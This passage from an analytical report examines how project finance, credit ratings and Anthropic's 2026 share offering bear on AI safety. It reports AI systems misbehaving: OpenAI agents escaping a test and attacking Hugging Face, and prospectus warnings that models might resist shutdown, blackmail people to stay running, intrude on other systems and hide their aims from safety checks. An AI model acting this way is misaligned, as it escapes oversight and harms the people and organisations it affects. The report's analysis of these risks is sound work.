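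Mandatory outside review would cost little, and the parties could enforce it without changing the rent. Clifford Chance recommends keeping promises about the building's service in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over them doesn't reduce the base rent. A safety review requirement could go in a similar agreement. If a tenant that refused the review had to pay an extra $10 million a month, a year of these charges would raise the example project's cover ratio from 1.33 to 1.47, so the lender would gain by enforcing them.

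This makes the threat believable, but the charge might be too small to matter. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, so it took in about $10 million every two hours. American judges might not enforce a much larger charge, since they can reject a payment that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it.

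Finally, lenders could ask for a right to replace the tenant after a serious safety breach, through a process like the one at Abernathy. A guarantor would pay rent during the search, and the old tenant would leave only when a new one was ready. For the example project, 90 days of guaranteed rent would total about $300 million.

Specialized equipment would make it harder to find a replacement tenant. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reported. Google could use a site full of its own chips, so it would be a natural replacement. But it would have to agree to this role in advance, and it might not want to take over a large data center just because another company had skipped a safety test.

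### When a cloud company is in between

At River Bend, a safety duty would have to pass through two contracts to reach Anthropic. Fluidstack would promise Hut 8 that Anthropic would follow certain rules, then put the same rules in its own contract with Anthropic. Reports of a breach would have to go back through Fluidstack, which might hesitate to report its most important customer and could itself be evicted for a breach it had no power to prevent.

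Existing clauses may not reach the developer. CoreWeave can let customers install their own equipment in the building without asking the landlord, provided the customers obey the lease and the law. A developer that only uses CoreWeave's computers over the internet installs nothing, so it's less clear that those duties would apply to it. A safety clause should therefore cover anyone who trains or runs a model on the site, including remotely.

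A cloud company can be useful to lenders because it sees more of what its customers do than a landlord does. It may know how many chips each customer is using and for how long, which would help an evaluator check whether the developer had reported all its large training runs. The lease could require the cloud company to keep records of this use and leave judgments about the models to the evaluator.

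Anthropic is starting to lease more capacity itself. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and operations, and Anthropic is the tenant. Leasing directly should make safety duties simpler to write and enforce, but Anthropic has already agreed the terms of many leases. By the end of June 2026, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

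### When a model runs at many sites

A lender finances one building, but a developer can train a model there and run copies of it anywhere else it has suitable computers. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. It uses capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software spreads work across several kinds of chip. If a landlord ordered Anthropic to stop running a model at one site, the company might be able to move the work to another.

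A clause limited to one building could still cover training, because a developer can't easily move a very large training run at short notice. A clause that covered only released models would miss much of what happens at these sites. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Models can also cause harm during such work, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

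The lease could instead require the developer to follow its safety policy everywhere. The lender would then have a remedy even if the developer moved the work, but it would be policing activity that it didn't finance and that its borrower couldn't see. The developer might also have to satisfy conflicting rules from dozens of landlords.

Company-wide clauses could also turn one incident into a financial crisis. Suppose ten projects like the one in the example lease to the same developer, and each loan treats a serious incident anywhere as an event of default. A single incident would put all these loans, with $9 billion in yearly debt payments, into default at once, even if the developer had made every lease payment on time. The lenders would probably waive the defaults to avoid a crisis, and the developer would know that. Lenders could avoid this problem by making an incident trigger a review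 and a pause in new lending, and reserving default for a project company that hides the incident or refuses to enforce the lease.

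## Do credit ratings reflect AI safety conduct?

Few lenders could investigate a developer's safety practices before every loan, but many already rely on credit ratings. If rating agencies took safety conduct into account, a careless developer would pay more to borrow even if no lender wrote a safety clause. In their published decisions from 2025 and 2026, the agencies cite debt, cash flow and dependence on a few customers, but apparently not how any company tests or releases its models.

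### What a rating measures and who pays for it

S&P and Fitch use a scale that starts at AAA to rate how likely a borrower is to repay. The lowest investment grade is BBB-, and investors call anything below it speculative grade or "junk". Moody's uses Aaa and Baa3 for the same two levels, and also considers how much lenders would lose after a default. If a bond has a 2% chance of default and its holders would then lose 40% of their money, the expected loss is 0.8%. Agencies also publish an outlook, which indicates whether they may raise or lower the rating over the next year or two.

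Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so investors can see them for free, but the agencies earn fees from the companies they judge. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which were advising Anthropic and OpenAI on their share offerings, reportedly lobbied the agencies to rate both companies investment grade once they listed. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares this pressure to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. It adds that people discuss the risks of AI finance much more openly than they discussed mortgage risks.

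A borrower can also choose which agencies to hire. S&P has rated no lease-backed data-center bond above single-A, while Moody's and Fitch have rated some triple-A, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* (2026). In one $1.4 billion deal, Moody's and Fitch rated two of the senior notes, one of them triple-A, while S&P and Fitch rated another at A. This doesn't prove the borrower was avoiding S&P's stricter view, but an agency that gave developers lower ratings for poor safety could lose business to one that didn't.

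### How governance enters the methods

S&P starts with a company's competitive position and financial ratios, then adjusts the result for other factors, including management and governance. That factor covers the board, risk management and the influence of controlling owners. Moody's scores a company's exposure to environmental, social and governance risks from 1 to 5, and separately scores how much they affect the rating. Its social risks include customer relations and responsible production. Fitch scores the relevance of individual issues, including customer welfare and data security, also from 1 to 5. A 5 means the issue is by itself a main reason for the rating, while a 3 means it has little or no effect.

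An AI safety failure could count under any of these methods, but only to the extent that it affected repayment. As with Norges Bank's expectations, a developer could do well on governance without having any rule for when to stop training a dangerous model.

The first ratings of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, show what agencies usually look for in governance. In June 2026, Moody's said balanced financial policies and a commitment to transparent governance were essential to its decision, according to TNOnline's *SpaceX recebe investment grade na Moody's, S&P e Fitch*. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all treated Elon Musk's concentrated control as a weakness, Asianet Newsable reported. A founder with that much control can take on too much debt, which directly concerns lenders. He can also overrule staff who want to delay a model, but press accounts of the ratings don't mention that risk.

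### How agencies rate data-center debt

Like project lenders, analysts who rate data-center bonds look at the tenant's credit and the lease terms. They also consider whether the project company can refinance. Many of these bonds allow 30 or 35 years for repayment, but investors expect their money back after five to seven years, usually from new borrowing. If nobody will refinance the debt, bondholders depend on the building still attracting tenants long after its first computers are obsolete.

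A guarantee can give part of a deal a higher rating than the rest. In a $35 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic in 2026, Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, which received an investment-grade rating. About $4.4 billion of junior debt had no guarantee, and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller agency, rated it BB+, one notch below investment grade. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* reports interest of 5.75% on the senior debt and 8.5% on the junior debt. Because of the guarantee, the senior debt's rating would hardly change if Anthropic's safety practices got worse, as long as Broadcom could pay.

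Guarantees can also spread losses. Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* notes that the insurers Ambac and MBIA guaranteed more than $1 trillion of bonds before the 2008 crisis. When agencies downgraded the insurers, the bonds they insured lost their high ratings too. If several AI developers stopped paying at once, a chip company that had guaranteed their debts could face the same problem.

### The reasons agencies gave in 2025 and 2026

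Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, is the best test of whether a developer's conduct can affect another company's rating. Moody's changed its outlook on Oracle to negative in July 2025 because it expected high debt and increasingly negative cash flow, as *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025) reports. S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026. It said it had underestimated the cost of Oracle's AI business, and forecast that the company would spend nearly $42 billion more than it took in that financial year, according to PPC Land (2026).

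S&P also worried about OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be unable to exit its data-center leases, or might be able to pass them on only at a lower rent. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own work. S&P's concern was OpenAI's ability to pay, and the published accounts of that concern don't mention OpenAI's safety practices.

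S&P's reasoning could count against caution. S&P said OpenAI's ability to pay depends partly on its models remaining market leaders. If OpenAI delayed a dangerous model and a rival overtook it, Oracle's credit could look weaker. S&P also tracks OpenAI's commitments to data-center operators and chip makers to gauge its prospects. Large commitments may show that OpenAI expects to grow, but it would still have to pay them during a pause.

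S&P made this decision days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it couldn't have considered the attack. It listed several things that could lead to another downgrade, including a negative view of the AI industry. That is broad enough to cover an incident that led governments to restrict AI. But in the two months after the attack, S&P did not publicly lower Oracle's rating because of it. In September, Koharki criticized S&P on financial grounds for being too lenient (*S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, 2026).

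S&P rated SpaceX BBB, Fitch BBB+ and Moody's Baa1, all investment grade, a few months after xAI's chatbot had spread sexualized images and drawn regulators' attention. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the episode as one of xAI's problems. Cloonan reports in *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say* that Moody's warned of "operational, regulatory, and ESG risks". Moody's was discussing data centers and the power plants built beside them rather than AI safety. The agencies' main concern about SpaceX's AI business was that it needed huge investment and might not earn enough.

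S&P excluded SpaceX's plans for the Moon, Mars and data centers in space from its rating because it could not yet quantify many of them, TNOnline reported. An analyst could easily leave out the risk of an AI catastrophe for the same reason, even if they took it seriously.

Press accounts leave out much of what rating agencies write, so a rating report could contain a brief remark about AI safety that no journalist repeated. But a safety problem serious enough to change a large technology company's rating would probably have made the news.

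### General research on AI

The agencies also publish research that doesn't change any company's rating. In August 2026, S&P examined how six technology companies pay for AI infrastructure. S&P was watching whether the companies could make money from AI, whether demand would last, and whether they were building too much, according to IT-Online's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). The related research listed in Moody's *AI's Infrastructure Boom* (2026) is about spending, borrowing and leases.

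Even these financial risks can be hard to measure. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said that financing tied to data centers and smaller AI firms may create obligations the agency doesn't capture (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026). A rating agency is unlikely to find a hidden flaw in a company's AI models if it can't find all of the company's debts.

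Public opposition to data centers shows how a social problem can affect credit analysis. In October 2026, S&P looked at 146 American projects that developers had delayed or canceled, about three-quarters of them because of local opposition. 董 reports in *警告“下调评级”数据中心，标普要给AI债务危机“火上浇油* that S&P warned a long delay could force a project to reduce the tenant's rent or let the tenant end the lease. S&P said the effect on ratings had been limited so far. Residents' complaints about noise or water mattered to S&P because they could stop a project and interrupt the rent. AI safety would probably affect a rating in the same way.

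### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic have ratings

KBRA has rated Anthropic BB+ with a positive outlook since June 2026. It lacked the data for a full financial model, so it used a risk-scoring system based on revenue, adjusted operating income and the company's forecasts. Another agency, Morningstar DBRS, rated junior debt in a later chip deal BB, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*.

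As of late November, Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings of Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, several large bond-fund managers expected the agencies to rate the company in the BB range because of its losses, its narrow business and about $900 billion of spending commitments, none of which concerns safety.

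OpenAI has no public rating from the three main agencies. AIR Platforms, a startup that uses AI to produce credit ratings, rated OpenAI as below investment grade and Anthropic as investment grade (Forbes Türkiye, *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu*, 2026). KBRA disagrees with the startup about whether Anthropic is investment grade. Lenders who want a widely accepted opinion on either developer will have to wait for the larger agencies to rate it.

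### From a safety incident to a missed payment

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month and spends it all, including $4 billion on computing that it can't cancel. It discovers that its newest model, which brings in 60% of revenue, can break out of a test environment, so it withdraws the model. The developer now earns $2 billion a month and loses $3 billion. With $30 billion in cash, it can last ten months. A three-month halt would cost $9 billion and might lead an agency to lower its outlook. If the halt lasted a year and the developer couldn't raise more money, it would miss payments and its lenders would turn to any guarantor for payment.

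To estimate the effect on a rating, an analyst would need the following figures.

| What happens | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|
| The developer halts a model | Its share of revenue and how long the halt may last |
| Customers leave or ask for refunds | How many can cancel, and how many would accept an older model |
| Computing payments continue | The amount due each month and how much the developer could cancel or sublet |
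| Victims sue and regulators impose fines | Likely costs, and how much insurance would cover |
| Cash runs down | Cash, unused credit and debts due soon |
| The developer misses a payment | What any guarantee covers, and whether the guarantor can afford it |
| Lenders take back the building or chips | What another company would pay to use them |

Most of these figures appear in financial records, but they only show how much a halt would cost. The analyst would need the developer's incident records and test results to estimate how likely a halt is.

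Cash makes a large difference. With $90 billion, the developer in the example could last 30 months. Anthropic had about $96 billion, according to NDTV Profit, and raised another $107 billion from its share offering and a private sale of shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly $70 billion in payments due over the next 12 months. Anthropic could cover those payments almost three times over with no revenue, though it would also have salaries and other costs. A halt of a few months would therefore give an agency little reason to expect a default, unless Anthropic also lost its customers or its ability to raise money later.

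### Equifax and Boeing

In 2017, hackers stole personal data on more than 145 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. Moody's changed its outlook on Equifax from stable to negative in May 2019. A Moody's spokesperson told CNBC that this was the first time a cyber incident had been a named factor in an outlook change, according to PYMNTS's *Moody’s Lowers Equifax Rating After Cyberattack*. Despite that headline, Moody's left the rating itself at Baa1.

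Moody's lowered its outlook on Equifax to negative about 20 months after the company disclosed its data breach, when it could see the cost. Equifax had just recorded a $690 million charge for lawsuits and fines, and Moody's expected it to spend about $400 million on cybersecurity in both 2019 and 2020 (MeriTalk, 2019). Moody's worried that revenue might not grow and cash flow would stay low. A weak market for consumer and mortgage lending also contributed, according to SecurityWeek's *Moody’s Downgrades Equifax Outlook to Negative Over 2017 Data Breach* (2019).

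Equifax's spending on security repairs therefore counted against its credit in the short term. But SC Media reports that Moody's might restore the stable outlook if cash flow recovered and the security risks and spending declined, so Equifax also had a financial reason to finish the repairs. An AI developer that spent heavily on better safeguards after an incident could also find that the spending initially counted against its credit.

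Boeing's ratings responded faster because regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash, in March 2019. That crash and the first, in October 2018, killed 346 people. Moody's changed its outlook on Boeing to negative in July 2019 and lowered the rating from A2 to A3 in December, as Boeing prepared to suspend 737 MAX production. The long grounding had raised Boeing's costs and prevented it from delivering the planes, and customers pay much of the price on delivery.

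In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the American regulator limited production. Moody's lowered Boeing to Baa3, its lowest investment-grade rating, that April. It expected Boeing to generate too little cash to cover debts due in 2025 and 2026.

Moody's acted after the harm in all of these cases. Its analysts didn't identify Equifax's weak security or the flaw in Boeing's flight-control software in time to warn lenders, and they probably couldn't have done so from financial records. The Boeing case also suggests that regulators can make ratings much more sensitive to safety. American regulators have no established way to take a dangerous AI model out of use, as they did with Boeing's planes, but the court orders that California and other states want against OpenAI could have a similar effect on its revenue.

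### Whether ratings could discipline developers

Supporters of including safety conduct in credit ratings can point out that many financial decisions already depend on ratings. One agency could examine a developer's safety practices on behalf of thousands of lenders, most of whom couldn't afford to do it themselves. Any resulting change in the rating would automatically affect loans with interest rates tied to it. On Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility, the difference between an A rating and BBB- is half a percentage point, or $75 million a year if the company borrows the full amount.

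Losing an investment-grade rating could cost a developer far more. NDTV Profit puts the American market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion, about five times the size of the junk-bond market. Many pension funds and insurers can't buy junk bonds or can buy only a few. A developer close to losing its investment-grade rating would therefore have a strong reason to fix a safety problem if an agency said the fix would preserve the rating.

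The main objection to using credit ratings to judge safety conduct is that they measure creditors' losses, not the public's. A developer could help a criminal do enormous damage to hospitals and still repay its bonds on time. Ratings are also less sensitive to a developer's own losses than share prices are, because shareholders lose money first. If an incident halved Anthropic's market value of about $1.18 trillion, its shareholders would lose about $590 billion, but its lenders might still expect full repayment.

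An agency could adjust its ratings for harm to the public, but that would make them less accurate as forecasts of repayment, which is what lenders use them for. It would do better to publish a separate safety opinion. Moody's took a step in this direction on cybersecurity in 2021, when it invested $250 million in BitSight, which scores companies' computer security. An AI safety opinion could cover harm to the public, but lenders wouldn't have to act on it, and a developer that expected a bad result could refuse to pay for one.

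## What happened when investors examined Anthropic's share offering

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its main risks in a prospectus. Among companies whose main business is building frontier models, Anthropic was the first to do this. In June 2026, it announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. It published the prospectus on October 26 and set the share price on November 18, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

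### What Anthropic told investors about the dangers

Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that its models might resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or get into other companies' systems, and that people could misuse them to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident.

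Anthropic said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This may be the most important warning for anyone doing due diligence. The models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could weaken the work meant to catch it. If new models arrive fast enough, Anthropic may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them.

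Readers disagreed about how candid the risk disclosures were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to list. The newsletter thezvi, after a close reading of the filing, argued that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. A long list gives a company legal protection for little effort, so its length alone is poor evidence of how dangerous the company is.

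The prospectus also gives investors a financial reason to want faster development. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company but said any slowdown would have to be industry-wide. Elsewhere in the filing, it warned that using models to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

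Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that restricting how customers use a model can be expensive. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic warned that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

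### About $800 billion or $900 billion of computing

Investors paid close attention to how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. After the October filing, thezvi put the total at roughly $800 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives a figure of $900.9 billion, taken from the company's latest filing before trading began.

The gap probably comes from what each figure includes. Earlier reports described $518 billion to $567 billion of planned spending on computing, and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Together, these come to between about $839 billion and $888 billion. This explanation works only if the spending figures don't already include the leases. Anthropic may also have signed more contracts between filings. The $900.9 billion figure is better to use because it is more recent and the company disclosed it as a total.

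Anthropic owes more than $70 billion of this within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The payments due by 2030 matter most for safety, because Anthropic would still have to make them during a pause in the next few years.

### What the banks had to check

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement or leaves out something important. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, but an underwriter can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. For audited accounts and other parts prepared by experts, the underwriter needs to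 show only that it had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

Courts expect underwriters to verify what managers tell them. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a federal court rejected the underwriters' defense because they had accepted managers' answers without checking them against the company's records. If Anthropic wrote that it runs automated classifiers on certain models, its banks should have asked for evidence that the classifiers were running. The banks' checks are not public.

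Suppose a developer sells shares at $83 and falsely states in its prospectus that outside experts have tested its newest model. The model causes an accident, investors learn that the statement was false, and the shares fall to $63. Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering could claim $2,000, less any part of the fall that had another cause. If the developer had sold 980 million shares, as Anthropic did, the claims could reach $19.6 billion. *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the banks on Anthropic's offering were due to share about $550 million in fees. Each bank's liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote, which can be far more than its fee.

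Suppose instead that the developer had truthfully written that no outsider had tested the model. After the same accident and fall in price, the buyer would have no claim under Section 11, because the prospectus misled nobody. American securities law is designed to give buyers the facts and let them decide which risks to accept. The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether its product is safe. Other laws might require the developer to reduce the danger or compensate victims, but disclosing the danger to investors creates no such duty.

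The law puts pressure on companies to disclose incidents that have already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing privacy failures as only a possible risk after it had found one in its Google+ social network. A developer whose models have already broken into outside systems would take a similar legal risk if it told investors only that this could happen. Underwriters therefore have good reason to ask for a list of past incidents, but much less reason to ask whether the developer has done enough to prevent future ones.

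### Who controls the company

Anthropic's shareholders have very different powers depending on their share class. The table draws on The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and thezvi.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, and together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters |
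| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | No vote on general matters |
| E | Employees | Votes on special matters only |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share, because each has one vote. Their control covers shareholder proposals and the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A proposal would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every public shareholder supported it. At Alphabet and Meta, founders get similar control by owning many shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% even if the company issued more ordinary shares.

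The trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It doesn't run the company from day to day, but the directors it appoints could replace the chief executive. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to thezvi, which also says the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

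Supporters of this structure can argue that it lets Anthropic put safety ahead of profit. Suppose the board delays a model for a year and the shares lose a quarter of their value. A hedge fund could ask shareholders to replace the directors at a company with one vote per share, but at Anthropic it couldn't remove those appointed by the trust and would need the founders' agreement to remove the rest. Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

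The same structure would also block shareholders who wanted more caution than Anthropic's founders do. Meta, for example, has a controlling founder, and it resisted shareholder activists who spent years raising children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reported. We can't know whether Meta would have acted sooner without a controlling founder, but its other shareholders had no way to make it act.

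Whether the structure makes Anthropic safer therefore depends mostly on how the founders and the trust use it. The founders' incentives are mixed. Each had shares worth more than $20 billion after the first day of trading. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. In February 2026, the company they run dropped its commitment to pause, even though it had no public shareholders to satisfy.

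Outside shareholders have one legal right that the founders can't outvote. Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. A medium-sized pension fund could meet that threshold. But directors meet their duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal conflict of interest, and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. A lawsuit might therefore succeed against a board that never considered safety, but probably not against one that considered it and released the model anyway.

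### Officials who asked for a delay or more information

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before the prospectus was public and asked the company to delay its IPO. News organizations reported the letter on October 15. Amodei had called for the industry to slow the development of advanced models, and Levine wrote that Anthropic should show the same prudence about "the timing of an IPO", according to Daily Sabah.

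The city's funds had $7 million in Anthropic, about 0.002% of their assets. CNA reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. Anthropic published its prospectus 11 days later.

Six state financial officers sent a second letter shortly before the sale. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) says they came from five Democratic-led states and asked Anthropic to explain how its warnings about catastrophic risk fit with its plan to list. They also asked for projections for delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. This request is more useful than a general call for caution because investors could use the answers to judge how long Anthropic could afford to wait before financial pressure led it to resume. Anthropic does not appear to have published such projections or a reply to either letter.

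More than 80 researchers, executives and academics also called Anthropic reckless in a statement that week. They said the company was trying to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that people could lose control of it, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters on the first day of trading.

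Investors with far more money than New York City alone had already failed to stop a similar offering. In May 2026, Levine joined New York State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, who runs the California pension fund CalPERS, in objecting to SpaceX's planned governance. Their institutions together managed more than $1 trillion, according to NYC Comptroller (2026). But SpaceX didn't need them to buy its shares, and it listed the next month with power still concentrated in Elon Musk's hands.

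### Why index funds buy anyway

An index fund promises to match the return of a list of companies, such as the Russell 3000, which covers most of the American stock market. When a company joins the list, the fund normally buys its shares, because leaving them out would make the fund's return differ from the list's. The fund's managers don't need to approve of the company's safety practices or read its prospectus. New York City's funds were due to become Anthropic shareholders this way.

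Index providers often count only the shares that the public can trade. Suppose a $10 billion fund tracks an index of companies worth $70 trillion. If the index counted only the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, worth about $95 billion after the first day, the fund would need to buy about $14 million worth. If it counted all of Anthropic's outstanding shares, the fund would need about $180 million worth. Under the first method, the fund would have to buy more as employees and early investors became free to sell. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that these locked-up shares will become available in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports.

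Indexes have different rules about when a new company can join. The S&P 500, which has traditionally required a record of profits, did not include Anthropic when it listed. But Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, which campaigns for financial regulation, expected that people with broad index funds would probably own Anthropic "within weeks", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. He worried mainly about financial risk, because the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also buy its shares, and broad funds already own shares in many of those companies.

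Index buying weakens the bargaining position of investors who want to make their investment conditional on safety. Index funds usually buy after a company lists, so they didn't provide the $81 billion, but other investors could buy in the offering knowing that the index funds would follow. Once they own shares, index funds can vote and talk to managers, although they can't easily threaten to sell.

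### The sale and the first day of trading

Prospective investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value before the sale. In early October, they thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5, they discussed valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Both reported cuts followed financial news, though safety concerns may have influenced some investors.

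Demand was then stronger than Anthropic had planned for. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that the company had intended to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

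Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said investors had ordered about six times the number of shares available, while Bloomberg reported nearly seven times, or roughly $500 billion of orders. Both could be right, because at $83 a share, $500 billion is about six times the value of the 980 million shares sold and about seven times that of the original 825 million. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, so real demand was probably lower. Even so, about half of the institutions that applied received nothing, according to The Irish Times. If a fund had refused to buy for safety reasons, Anthropic's banks could have given its shares to one of those institutions.

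The shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. That valued Anthropic at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others could still receive. Anthropic could have raised about $13.6 billion more by selling its new shares at the closing price. The main American indexes fell that day, so the rise was not part of a general rush into technology stocks.

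The sale does not appear to have led to any safety condition or change in voting rights. The founders had 50.1% in the draft that Reuters saw in September and still had it in the revised prospectus. The terms that did change were the price and the number of shares, because investors wanted to buy more.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. This goes further than the prospectus, in which thezvi reads Anthropic as leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. But Amodei named no test result that would trigger a delay, and courts often treat assurances this general as too vague to support a fraud claim.

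He also said the offering strengthened Anthropic's resolve by improving its finances, which the figures partly support. During a complete halt, Anthropic would owe $70 billion on its computing commitments in the first year and about $127 billion in the second, if the rest of the $450 billion due by 2030 were spread evenly over the next three years. If it earned nothing and had no other costs, the $131.8 billion it held in June would last about 18 months. The $237.2 billion it held after the sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*, would last about 28 months.

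By this measure, the offering that Levine wanted to delay made a 24-month pause affordable. A real pause would probably be easier to afford because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, although it might lose customers to rivals. But Anthropic can also spend the new money on training more powerful models sooner, and the buyers of its shares have no contract that requires either choice.

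### OpenAI's decision to wait

Sam Altman attributed the postponement of OpenAI's listing to safety concerns, which is plausible because the company had just had a summer of serious incidents. OpenAI would also have had a legal reason to wait, because a prospectus would have had to describe those incidents, the federal investigation and, by November, the lawsuits from California and other states.

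Safety probably wasn't the only reason for OpenAI to delay its listing. News organizations had reported in June that it might do so, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to The Paypers, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believed the company would be ready to go public by 2027, which suggests that it also needed time to prepare. Conditions for selling AI shares were getting worse too, although Anthropic's sale later showed that investors would still buy.

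Postponing the listing didn't require OpenAI to slow its research or stop raising money. Two sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure private investors before Anthropic listed, and it raised $11 billion in November. OpenAI did pause some training during this period, but it could have done that even if it had listed. The delay left outsiders worse off in one respect, because OpenAI did not have to publish a prospectus that its underwriters had checked.

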